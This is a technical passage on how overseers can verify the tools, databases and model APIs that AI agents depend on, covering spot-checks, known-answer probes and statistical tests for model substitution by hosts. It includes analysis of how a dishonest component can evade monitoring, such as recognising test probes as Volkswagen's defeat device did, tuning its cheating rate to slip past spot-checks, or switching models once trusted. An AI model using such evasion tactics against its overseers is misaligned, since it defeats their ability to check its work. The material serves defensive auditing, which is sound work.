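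The classifier is still a poor substitute for checking the database. Half of the runs it flagged at that setting were fine. Its score dropped to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the system's state directly where the stakes are high. For an order of 200 chairs, the company should read the order record directly rather than through the sales agent, which might repeat its claim.

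### Results that are cheaper to check than to produce

Checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than finding it. If a component proposes a combination of suppliers that can deliver 200 chairs by June for $24,000, a program can quickly check the number of chairs, the dates and the cost, but it can't as easily confirm that no cheaper combination exists. Similarly, it's quick to look up each clause that a contract summary quotes, but finding a clause it left out means searching the whole contract.

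For matrix multiplication, a quick check can cover the entire answer. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose the company is furnishing two offices and uses an outside service to calculate the bills. Office 1 needs 120 chairs and 10 desks, and office 2 needs 80 chairs and 5 desks. Supplier 1 charges $118 for a chair and $300 for a desk, and supplier 2 charges $125 and $280. Write the quantities as a matrix *Q*, with a row for each office, and the prices as a matrix *P*, with a column for each supplier. The product *QP* then gives each office's bill from each supplier. The service returns this matrix, *C*:

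| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | $17,160 | $17,800 |
| Office 2 | $10,940 | $11,040 |

The last figure should be $11,400. To look for errors without redoing the whole multiplication, the company makes a random vector *r* by flipping a coin for each supplier and writing down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It then calculates *Q*(*Pr*) and *Cr* and compares them.

Suppose both coins land heads. Then *Pr* adds up the two suppliers' prices, giving $243 for a chair from each and $580 for a desk from each. Multiplying by the quantities gives $34,960 for office 1 and $22,340 for office 2. Adding up the rows of the service's table gives $34,960 and $21,980. The figures for office 2 differ, so the table is wrong. The check finds this error whenever supplier 2's coin lands heads. If that coin lands tails, the check leaves out the faulty column, so one round misses the error with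 probability 1/2.

A correct product passes every round, while a wrong one passes a round with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let *D* = *QP* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The *i*th entry of *Dr* equals *d* × *r*<sub>*j*</sub> + *s*, where *s* depends only on the other coins. Once those have been flipped, *s* is fixed, and the entry is *s* if the last coin lands tails and *s* + *d* if it lands heads. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error. With fresh coins each time, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576.

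The check saves nothing when there are two suppliers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion individual multiplications, while one round of the check takes about three million and 20 rounds take 60 million. If the entries are rounded decimals, the comparison also needs a small tolerance.

The bound holds even if the provider is cheating, as long as the company flips the coins after receiving the answer. The provider can't arrange its errors to avoid a vector that hasn't been chosen yet. But the check covers only the arithmetic. The outdated $118 is part of *P*, so it enters both sides of the comparison and passes every round.

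### Related requests

Few components have an equivalent of Freivalds' check. Metamorphic testing can be used more widely. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester sends two requests whose answers must have a known relation to each other. The searches for "software" and "software testing" mentioned earlier are one such pair. If the relation doesn't hold, at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

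The purchasing agent could test the price database by asking for all chairs under $150, then those under $120, then those from $120 to $149.99. The last two lists should add up to the first. Suppose there are 30 chairs in the cheaper group and 35 in the more expensive one, but the database silently cuts every list off at 50 items. The agent would receive lists of 50, 30 and 35 chairs. Since 30 and 35 make 65, the first list must be incomplete.

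To check the contract summary, the company could ask the other firm's agent to list every obligation in the whole contract, then send it only pages 21 to 40 and ask again. Any obligation on the second list must also be on the first. An agent that drops everything after the 25th page it receives would process the 20-page extract in full, so the late-delivery clause on page 31 would appear only on the second list.

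Each test requires at least one extra request and works only if the relation holds for a healthy component. Some search engines broaden a query that has few matches, so a narrower search can legitimately return more items. An overseer who doesn't know this will get false alarms. Comparing answers also can't reveal an error that affects all of them consistently. For example, if a price database stopped updating last week, its old prices will still be consistent with each other.

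Against Tuesday's four faults, the checks perform as follows:

| Check | Stale price | Tilted search ranking | Shortened contract summary | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Date and source | Caught if the price is dated | Missed | Caught if the summary lists the pages covered | Caught if the reply names the real model |
| Earlier results | Caught if a newer quote is on file | Missed | Caught if page references stop early | Missed |
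| State after the action | Caught, perhaps too late | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Related requests | Missed | Usually missed | Caught | Usually missed |

### How well agents notice faults unaided

All these checks take work to set up, so it would help if agents could spot bad results themselves. In their 2024 broken-calculator experiments, Sun and colleagues also gave models the easier task of only accepting or rejecting the calculator's output. Half of the outputs were correct. Without any warning, GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. Detection depended more on how many characters were wrong than on the size of the error, and it fell sharply for answers above a million. Warnings made the smaller models also reject many correct outputs. These models are long out of date, and researchers have since started studying agents that use several tools in sequence.

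The most encouraging of the newer results come from *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the belief-revision study in which agents recovered from a corrupted tool output in 87.5% of judged runs. It tested three models on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers took successful runs and replaced a tool output that the answer depended on. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%, depending on the kind of corruption. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice evidence that was wrong but fluently written.

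In most of the recoveries, the agent didn't report the fault, which is fine for the user but a problem for the overseer. With a correct final answer and no fault in the log, the run looks just like one in which every tool worked. The overseer can't count the faults or report them to the provider, and the faulty component stays in use until it fails on a task where the agent has no other evidence. Even a successful task can contain a bad value. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests with faults from production incidents, corrupted values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where this could be traced, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed.

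The high recovery rate also depends on the later tool outputs being sound. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the search results given to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same quiz. The model scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results and 22.3 with none. It scored 39.1 when the first result was misleading but later ones could be accurate. It scored 9.5, less than half its score with no results, when the search kept returning plausible but wrong articles. GPT-4o fell from 52.7 without results to 2.8 when every search returned the wrong paragraphs.

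More recent models do no better when a wrong value feeds directly into the next step. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks that each required a chain of tool calls, with a tool made to return well-formed but wrong data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked and about 6% when a tool returned wrong data. The result was no better when the tool was wrong only once and a second call would have returned the right value. Warning the model about possible failures and suggesting ways to recover raised its success rate to 25–28%. With the same warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 43% when the fault was temporary and 34% when it was permanent. In *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), disturbing a tool's output likewise hurt seven models more than disturbing its interface, the user's request or the running environment.

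### Too much trust and too little

An agent trained to be more suspicious of tool results can also reject good ones. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this error. In 750 of its tasks, the tool returns a correct value that differs from what a model would probably remember, and a model that answers from memory fails. Another 250 tasks require no tool, so calling one is a mistake.

The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used its tools correctly in 86.33% of the 750 tasks. Most failures occurred because models never called the tool. Except for two Llama-3.1 models, the models called the tool and then ignored its result in only 0.67% to 5.48% of tasks. But by a stricter automatic count, Soni found that the median model ignored 12.24% of results in finance, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. The finance tasks involve figures such as share prices, for which a model may remember a plausible older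 value. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake even when its database works correctly. It might receive the correct price of $131 but order at $118, a price it remembers from training.

A good score on one of these benchmarks can therefore hide a serious weakness. A model that copies every tool output would do well on Soni's 750 tasks but fail Sun and colleagues' broken-calculator test. A model that always trusts its memory could pass the calculator test if it is good at arithmetic, but would do poorly on Soni's tasks. To measure whether an agent trusts the right results, a test has to mix sound and faulty ones and report both the false-alarm rate and the power.

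How much an agent should trust a tool also depends on how good its own answer is. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tool evidence can help when a model's belief is weak but can also overwrite a strong, correct belief. Most of the harm occurs when the model has better grounds for its own answer than the tool usually provides. In *ToolGate* (2026), which tested questions about images, models that already had the right answer abandoned it in 43 of 309 cases after receiving a wrong tool output. Those models could reasonably have trusted the image, but the purchasing agent has no comparable evidence about a price that changed last week.

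Suppose the price database is right in 95 of 100 lookups and the agent's memory in 20. If the agent detects faults as well as Kraishan's agents did, it will doubt about 3 of the 5 wrong prices and 25 of the 95 right ones. If it replaces every price it doubts with one from memory, it will have about 75 correct prices, 20 fewer than if it had believed them all. Its doubts could still be useful if they led it to check the price with the supplier or in a second database.

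## Sending requests whose answers are already known

An overseer who doubts the price database can test it without waiting for the agent to come across a wrong price. Someone can phone a supplier, learn that a chair costs $131 today, and then query the database for that chair's price. This known-answer probe shows whether one reply is correct. To judge a component that is right most of the time, the overseer needs many probes that resemble the agent's real work.

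### Building the set

The best source of probes is the agent's own history. The overseer draws past requests at random from the logs, removes confidential details and has a person establish the correct answers. A random sample has roughly the same mix of topics, lengths and difficulty as the real work, whereas made-up questions tend to be short and easy. Easy probes are poor at detecting substitution. If a large model and a small one both answer 99% of them correctly, swapping one for the other barely changes the score. Questions that neither model can answer don't reveal a swap either. An overseer mainly worried about substitution can favour questions that only the large model tends to get right, but the score then no longer measures the quality of everyday work.

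Establishing answers by hand is expensive. This has long been a problem for crowdsourcing platforms, which pay people online for small jobs such as labelling pictures and check their work with "gold questions" whose answers are known. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a way to produce such questions in bulk. People audit examples that workers have already labelled and decide how to alter them, and a program then uses those alterations to create new questions. The purchasing company could similarly insert a late-delivery clause on a random page of a 40-page contract and ask the other firm's agent for a summary, which must mention the clause. If that agent drops everything after page 25, there is a 96% chance that it will miss the clause in at least one of seven such contracts.

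A probe also needs an answer that a program can check however the reply is worded. *AgentProv* (2026), which proposes a test for model APIs, warns that comparing the wording of replies can lead to false accusations, because an honest provider may add its own standing instructions that change how the model writes.

Before relying on the probes, the overseer runs them several times while the component is working well and records the average score and how much it varies. With 200 probes and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most about 2.1 percentage points, so nearly all runs should score between 86% and 94%. If the scores vary more than that, something besides chance is affecting them, perhaps the load on the provider's machines at different hours, and the calculations below would be too optimistic.

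Some answers go out of date, so each price in the set needs an expiry date, and someone should recheck a "wrong" reply before counting it against the database. Questions whose answers never change, such as what the chair cost on 1 March last year, would not reveal that the database stopped updating last week. To test whether prices are current, the company could ask a friendly supplier to tell it whenever a price changes, and then query the database a day later.

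Probes can also leak. A model provider may train later models on the requests it receives, and probes posted online may end up in anyone's training data. After that, a correct answer may only show that the model has memorised it. The overseer should therefore keep the probes private, retire each one after a few uses and add new ones from recent traffic. *KBF* (2026), an auditing method based on factual questions, includes scripts that generate new probes. Replacing the whole set at once would make the old baseline useless, so the overseer should run old and new probes side by side for a while. If the component does much better on the old probes, and both sets were equally hard to begin with, a leak is a likely reason.

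### How many probes to send

Suppose a fraction *p* of a component's responses are bad. The chance that *n* independent requests all get good responses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To meet at least one bad response with 95% probability, the overseer needs (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If 1% of responses are bad, it takes 299 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad response. If 0.03% are bad, the rate Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, it takes about 10,000. These figures assume that the overseer recognises every bad response and that a healthy component never produces one.

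When healthy components also make mistakes, the overseer has to detect a fall in accuracy. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the normal accuracy and *p*<sub>1</sub> the reduced one. The number of probes needed is approximately

*n* = [ ( *z*<sub>α</sub> √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub> √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) ) / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) ]<sup>2</sup>.

Here *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842 for a power of 80%. The two square roots measure how much a single answer varies at each level of accuracy. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, the top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336 = 0.776. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives about 670 probes. The overseer raises an alarm if the component answers 590 or fewer correctly.

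The number of probes needed rises steeply as the drop gets smaller. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 70 probes, but a drop to 89% takes about 5,700. The formula assumes the 90% is exact. If the overseer has to estimate it from a baseline run of the same size, the baseline run and the test run each need about 1,400 probes. Repeating the test every month raises further questions about false alarms.

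A rule of thumb from crowdsourcing requires far fewer probes. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that earlier research recommended setting the number of gold questions for each worker to the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. By that rule, a component that handles 10,000 requests would get 100 probes, which can reliably detect a fall of about 8 points with the error rates above. That may be enough to sort good workers from careless ones, but it would miss most of the smaller declines in a model API.

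### Aiming at a suspected topic

Random probes are inefficient when a fault affects only some requests. Suppose a gateway saves money by sending very long requests to a weaker model. Long requests make up 2% of the company's traffic, and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.1%, and detecting that change would take about 7,000 random probes. If the overseer suspects long requests and sends only those, seven probes are enough. If three or more wrong answers trigger an alarm, the test raises a false alarm 2.6% of the time when there is no fault and detects the fault 85% of the time when there is one.

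The saving depends on guessing correctly, since seven short probes would not reveal this fault. The list of dependencies is a good source of guesses, because the promises and known policies in it suggest where a provider might have a reason to provide worse results. Testing many guesses makes false alarms more likely. An overseer who runs the seven-probe test on 20 topics has about a 41% chance of at least one alarm from a healthy component, so it makes sense to repeat any failed test with new probes before acting on it. Some of the budget should still go to random probes, which can find faults nobody suspected.

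### Spot-checking

The overseer can also mix requests with known answers into the component's ongoing work. The theory behind this practice was developed in volunteer computing, where projects such as SETI@home ran calculations on hundreds of thousands of idle home computers. Anyone could join, including people who would deliberately return false results, and checking results by doing every calculation twice would have doubled the computation needed.

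In *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems*, Sarmenta (2002) described a defence that requires less extra work. With some probability *q*, the project gives a worker a job whose correct result it already knows or will check itself. If the worker returns a wrong result, the project throws out everything that worker has submitted and, if possible, bars it from returning. At *q* = 10%, the project hands out about 11% more jobs than it otherwise would.

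Suppose a component corrupts a fraction *s* of its results and the overseer checks a fraction *q* of them. Each result has a probability *qs* of being both checked and corrupt, so the component goes undetected through *n* results with probability (1 − *qs*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* = 10% and *s* = 5%, *qs* is 0.5%, and the chance of going undetected falls below 5% after 598 results. By then the overseer has made about 60 checks and received about 30 corrupt results.

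Suppose a job has *n* requests, each with a probability *q* of being a test with a known answer, and a component corrupts a fraction *s* of its results. If the component knows *q*, it can get more corrupt results past the tests by cheating less often. The average number that escape detection is *ns*(1 − *qs*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is highest when *s* is about 1/(*qn*). The component therefore does best by corrupting about 1/*q* results in total, or ten when *q* is 10%. It then has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and on average about 3.7 corrupt results remain. That average hardly depends on the length of the job, so the share of corrupt results shrinks as the job gets longer.

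This guarantee depends on the project being able to throw out old results and keep barred workers out, and an agent's owner may not be able to do either. The purchasing company can't easily throw out results once it has bought the chairs, so for large orders it should finish the checks before buying. A saboteur who can return under a new name after a few jobs does much more damage, and the operators of most shadow APIs could easily return this way because they have no verifiable identity.

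### From passed checks to a credibility score

A component that has passed 100 checks deserves more trust than one that has passed two. Sarmenta expressed this as a credibility score, which is the estimated probability that a result is correct given everything known about the worker. Before any checks, the score is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the assumed fraction of workers who are saboteurs. After *k* passed checks, it is at least

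1 − [*f* / (1 − *f*)] × 1/(*ke*), where *e* ≈ 2.718.

The second factor comes from the worst case. A saboteur who corrupts a fraction *s* of results passes *k* checks and then gives a bad result with probability *s*(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is at most 1/(*ke*) for any *s*. If a fifth of components are bad, a new component's score starts at 80%. After 20 passed checks the score is at least 99.5%, but reaching 99.9% takes 92 checks and reaching 99.99% takes about 920.

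The overseer can accept results only from components whose score is above a set threshold. When a score is too low, the overseer runs more checks or has a second worker repeat the job. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta simulated 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs. Combining spot-checks with repeated jobs kept errors to one in a million and took about three times the normal running time. Sarmenta extrapolated that simple majority voting would have taken more than 32 times the normal running time.

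Sarmenta's formula assumes that honest workers never fail a check, which isn't true of language models or of the price database. For these, the overseer can update the odds that the service is healthy after each probe. In the earlier example, a healthy database answers 95% of probes correctly and a faulty one 80%. Each right answer therefore multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. If the odds start at four to one, 19 right answers and one wrong one give a 96% probability that the database is healthy, while 16 right and four wrong give 20%.

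Both scores assume the component behaves the same way throughout. A dishonest provider could serve the real model until its credibility was high and then switch to another, so passes should count for less as they age.

### When the component recognises the test

These calculations fail if the component can tell a probe from a real request. If it recognises 90% of the probes and answers those correctly, catching it takes about 6,000 results instead of 600. If it recognises all of them, no number of probes will catch it.

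Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during official tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, citing the agency's violation notice, reports that the software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Tests were easy to recognise because a car in a test laboratory runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

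Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down hills. A scan beforehand had shown no fault codes. On the road, one car emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another at 5 to 20 times. Both were well below the limit in the laboratory.

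One of the two cars met the standard on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on, so driving on a real road did not always reveal the problem. An overseer who disguises the probes but sends only simple ones could be misled in the same way.

More frequent official tests would not have helped either. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that neither the manufacturers' required tests of cars already on the road nor the agency's own laboratory tests of a few dozen cars a year had found anything. One week after accusing Volkswagen, the agency sent manufacturers a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), telling them to expect extra tests under any driving conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. The letter named no particular conditions, so manufacturers could not program cars to recognize them.

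A provider could recognise probes by similar clues, such as a separate account, a question that arrives every hour on the hour, text from a well-known benchmark, or a request with no conversation before or after it. Probes should therefore go through the agent's own account and gateway, with the same instructions and tool definitions as real requests, at irregular times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) similarly aims for prompts that a provider can't pick out as suspicious and send to the genuine model.

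Reusing probes makes them easier to recognize. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that workers flag gold questions when a small pool repeats, and *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that workers can identify them by pooling what they have seen. A model provider can do this alone because it sees all its customers' requests. If several customers use the same published probes, the provider can recognize them by their repetition.

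The most reliable way to disguise the checks is to use real requests. The agent looks up its prices as usual, and after the replies have arrived, the overseer picks 10% of them at random and phones the suppliers to check the prices. The database cannot treat the checked requests differently, because nobody has chosen them yet. Someone has to find each correct answer afterwards, so each check takes more work than reusing a stored set.

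### Test sets that model developers publish

Many companies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, through outside hosts. A host's customers may not have time to build hundreds of probes, but some model developers publish their own. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which tests how well hosts handle tool calls, a model's structured requests for the agent software to run a tool.

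The verifier sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. *Trigger similarity* measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official one. It is an F1 score: twice the number of requests on which both models call a tool, divided by the sum of the two models' total calls. *Schema accuracy* is the share of the host's tool calls whose contents have the right format.

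The official API doesn't match itself perfectly because the model's replies vary. In repeated runs with K2 Thinking, it averaged 76% on trigger similarity and never scored below 75.81%. Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. For another model, K2 0905, the average was 84% and the pass mark was 80%. These margins are several times wider than the variation Moonshot reports, so a host can pass while behaving measurably differently from the official API.

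The most recent results in the verifier date from 15 November 2025. Nine of 11 outside hosts passed on trigger similarity for K2 Thinking, and ten of 12 did for K2 0905. Some of them show why the two measures are both necessary:

| Model and host | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, official API | 1,958 | 76% (average) | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Fireworks | 1,703 | 73% or more | 100% |
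| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| K2 0905, official API | 1,274 | 84% (average) | 100% |
| K2 0905, Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 71.96% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Groq's tool calls were all correctly formatted, but Groq too often differed from the official API on which requests led to a tool call. Together made tool calls on roughly the right requests, but more than a quarter of those calls were badly formatted. An agent can catch a badly formatted call with a simple check, whereas a missing call looks like an ordinary reply.

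The counts also show what kind of mistake a host makes. Together with the F1 scores, they imply that Chutes called a tool in about 98% of the cases where the official API did, but also in about 1,750 others. Nebius called one in only about 38% of the official cases. For K2 0905, Chutes passed comfortably on format, with 96.70%, and also met the trigger threshold, so a host's result for one model is a poor guide to its results for other models.

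Moonshot lists mostly accidental causes, such as outdated software, wrongly formatted ID codes for earlier tool calls, and the lack of a setting that forces replies to follow the schema. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used the verifier to debug vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The resulting advice was to use versions of K2 with an updated chat template, the code that formats a conversation for the model. A low score is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Moonshot also tested many hosts through OpenRouter, a gateway that could have caused some of the differences.

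Moonshot AI has since widened the tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the K2.6 model, reports that many complaints about poor scores came from wrong sampling settings, but that larger tests then found widespread differences between hosts. The newer verifier first checks whether a host enforces the right settings. It then tests text recognition in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose memory bugs and the effects of quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory), both of which short tests can miss. Moonshot gives the official API's scores on three of the tests, including 98.4% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam. It promises a public ranking of hosts but gives no results for them on that page.

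A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so few customers will repeat it every day. Customers can still run parts of it. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a third-party version, sends the public tool-call requests to any host and compares the replies with stored official replies.

Public test sets are the easiest for a host to recognise. Half of the 4,000 tool-call requests can be downloaded, and any host that Moonshot has tested could have the other half in its logs. AIME questions are also public, so a substituted model might have learned the answers in training. Moonshot also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to the same models as the hosts it grades. The published sets are best for finding honest mistakes in a host's setup. If a host passed them, the purchasing company would have a reason to try it. Private probes made from the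 company's own orders would show whether the host also does well on the work it is paid for.

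## Comparing a model API with a trusted copy

A known-answer probe tests only whether a reply is right. Two models that answer a question correctly will usually word the answer differently, and each model's wording is fairly consistent. An overseer with a trusted copy of the advertised model can therefore check an API by comparing its wording with the copy's, even on prompts that have no correct answer.

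### The two-sample problem

The overseer sends the same prompts with the same settings to the API and to the trusted copy, which serves as the reference. For an open-weight model, the overseer can run the reference on rented machines. Outsiders can't run a proprietary model, but a customer of a gateway or reseller can use the developer's own API as the reference. A customer who buys directly from the developer has no such reference and can only watch for changes over time.

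Since a model's replies vary by chance, the overseer must check whether the API's replies differ from the reference's by more than chance would explain. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the reference gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q* for every prompt. A test measures the gap between the two sets of replies and calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

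The main difficulty is the number of possible replies. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, picks each token from a list of 128,256, so there are more than 10<sup>255</sup> possible replies of 50 tokens. Two samples of a few hundred replies may have no replies in common, even if they come from the same model, so a practical test has to reduce each reply to something simpler.

### Model Equality Testing

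Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies character by character. Their measure of similarity, the Hamming kernel, is the number of positions at which two replies have the same character. From it they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average matches between two reference replies) + (average matches between two API replies) − 2 × (average matches between a reference reply and an API reply).

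If one model wrote all the replies, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the purchasing company asks the reference and the API three times each to describe a chair in one word. The reference returns "firm", "firm" and "fine", and the API returns "good", "good" and "fine".

- Within the reference's replies, the two copies of "firm" match in four positions, and each "firm" matches "fine" in two. The average is 8/3, or 2.67.
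- Within the API's replies, the two copies of "good" match in four positions, and "good" and "fine" match in none. The average is 4/3, or 1.33.
- Of the nine pairs with one reply from each side, "fine" and "fine" match in four positions, two pairs of "firm" and "fine" match in two, and the rest match in none. The average is 8/9, or 0.89.

The MMD is therefore 2.67 + 1.33 − 2 × 0.89 = 2.22. The company can judge whether this is large with a permutation test, which shuffles the replies between the two sides and recalculates the MMD. There are 20 ways to divide six replies into two groups of three, and eight of them give an MMD of at least 2.22, so the p-value is 8/20, or 40%. The two sets look quite different, but six replies are far too few to show that the sets came from different models.

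The real test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. It collected an average of ten replies per prompt from both the API and the trusted copy, and compared only replies to the same prompt. In simulations with five open-weight models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and against watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were all computer code. It always detected when a model was replaced with one from another family, but its power was about 75% for similar members of the Llama family.

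In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies sold four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at the common 16-bit precision, and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Testing even the most expensive endpoint cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts.

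In one example of what the test picks up, the prompt was the start of a passage about a book of interviews with makers of horror films. All three published replies from Perplexity gave St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year. The full-precision model gave a different publisher or year each time, or none at all. Perplexity's version evidently varied its replies less, which could come from a sampling setting as easily as from altered weights. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

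Every Together AI endpoint passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantization. The paper reports that Liang co-founded Together AI and that none of the audited providers saw the results before publication.

### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider can easily notice a customer who sends the same Wikipedia passage ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test that sends each prompt to the API only once and uses prompts from real chatbot conversations. The overseer has to run the trusted copy locally, because that copy answers each prompt 100 times and scores all the replies.

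The score measures how improbable a reply's tokens are under the reference model. At each position, the model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. For example, a five-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 4, 1 and 20 scores 0.88. A reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens would score zero.

The test then finds the place of the API's reply among the 100 local ones:

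*r* = (number of local replies with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / 100,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 local replies score lower, four score the same and *U* is 0.5, then *r* is 0.64. If the API serves the same model with the same settings, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One value therefore shows nothing, but values from many prompts should be spread evenly.

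The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. With *n* values in ascending order, it calculates

ω<sup>2</sup> = 1/(12*n*) + the sum over *i* of [ (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>*i*</sub> ]<sup>2</sup>.

For five prompts, the evenly spaced values would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the measured values are 0.12, 0.35, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.90, ω<sup>2</sup> is 0.03, which gives no reason for suspicion. If they are 0.64, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.97, the API's replies are consistently less expected than the local ones, and ω<sup>2</sup> is 0.77. If the API served the same model as the local copy, ω<sup>2</sup> would exceed about 0.46 in only 5% of tests.

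The researchers used 100 prompts, so each rank-based test needs 100 replies from the API and 10,000 from the local model. They compared it with the MMD test, using the same number of API calls for both. In each comparison, they sent an increasing share of requests to an altered model. Averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, the rank-based test had a power of 39%, 64% and 59% against 4-bit versions of three small models, compared with 21%, 63% and 50% for MMD. Against 8-bit versions, neither test averaged more than 16%, so an overseer worried about mild quantization would learn little from either test with this many API calls.

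The comparison also exposed a weakness of the Hamming kernel. In every trial, the MMD test flagged the model Mistral on a service run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The service had dropped the space at the beginning of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials. The rank-based test had flagged it in 19% of trials without that correction.

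### API-TAIL and the composite null

Both tests compare the API with one way of running the model, or two in Gao and colleagues' audit. But honest providers run the same model in many ways. They choose the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words, and some apply penalties that discourage repetition. Many add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's request. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that the choice of program used to run the model can by itself shift benchmark scores enough to change which of two models ranks higher. A fair test must not flag any legitimate way of serving the model. Statisticians call such a set of acceptable possibilities a composite null.

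In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test around this requirement to detect partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Partial substitution is very hard to detect with MMD. If a share ρ of the replies comes from the substitute, the true MMD is ρ<sup>2</sup> times its value under full substitution, so replacing one reply in ten leaves only 1% of the signal. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) argues that an audit for partial substitution should count replies that point to the substitute instead of comparing averages, because most replies contain no evidence of it.

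Mei and colleagues' test relies on the fact that an unusual but honest setting makes all the replies a little less typical of the model, while partial substitution makes a few replies very untypical and leaves the rest unchanged.

The test starts by scoring each reply on a local copy of the advertised model. The surprisal of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The score is

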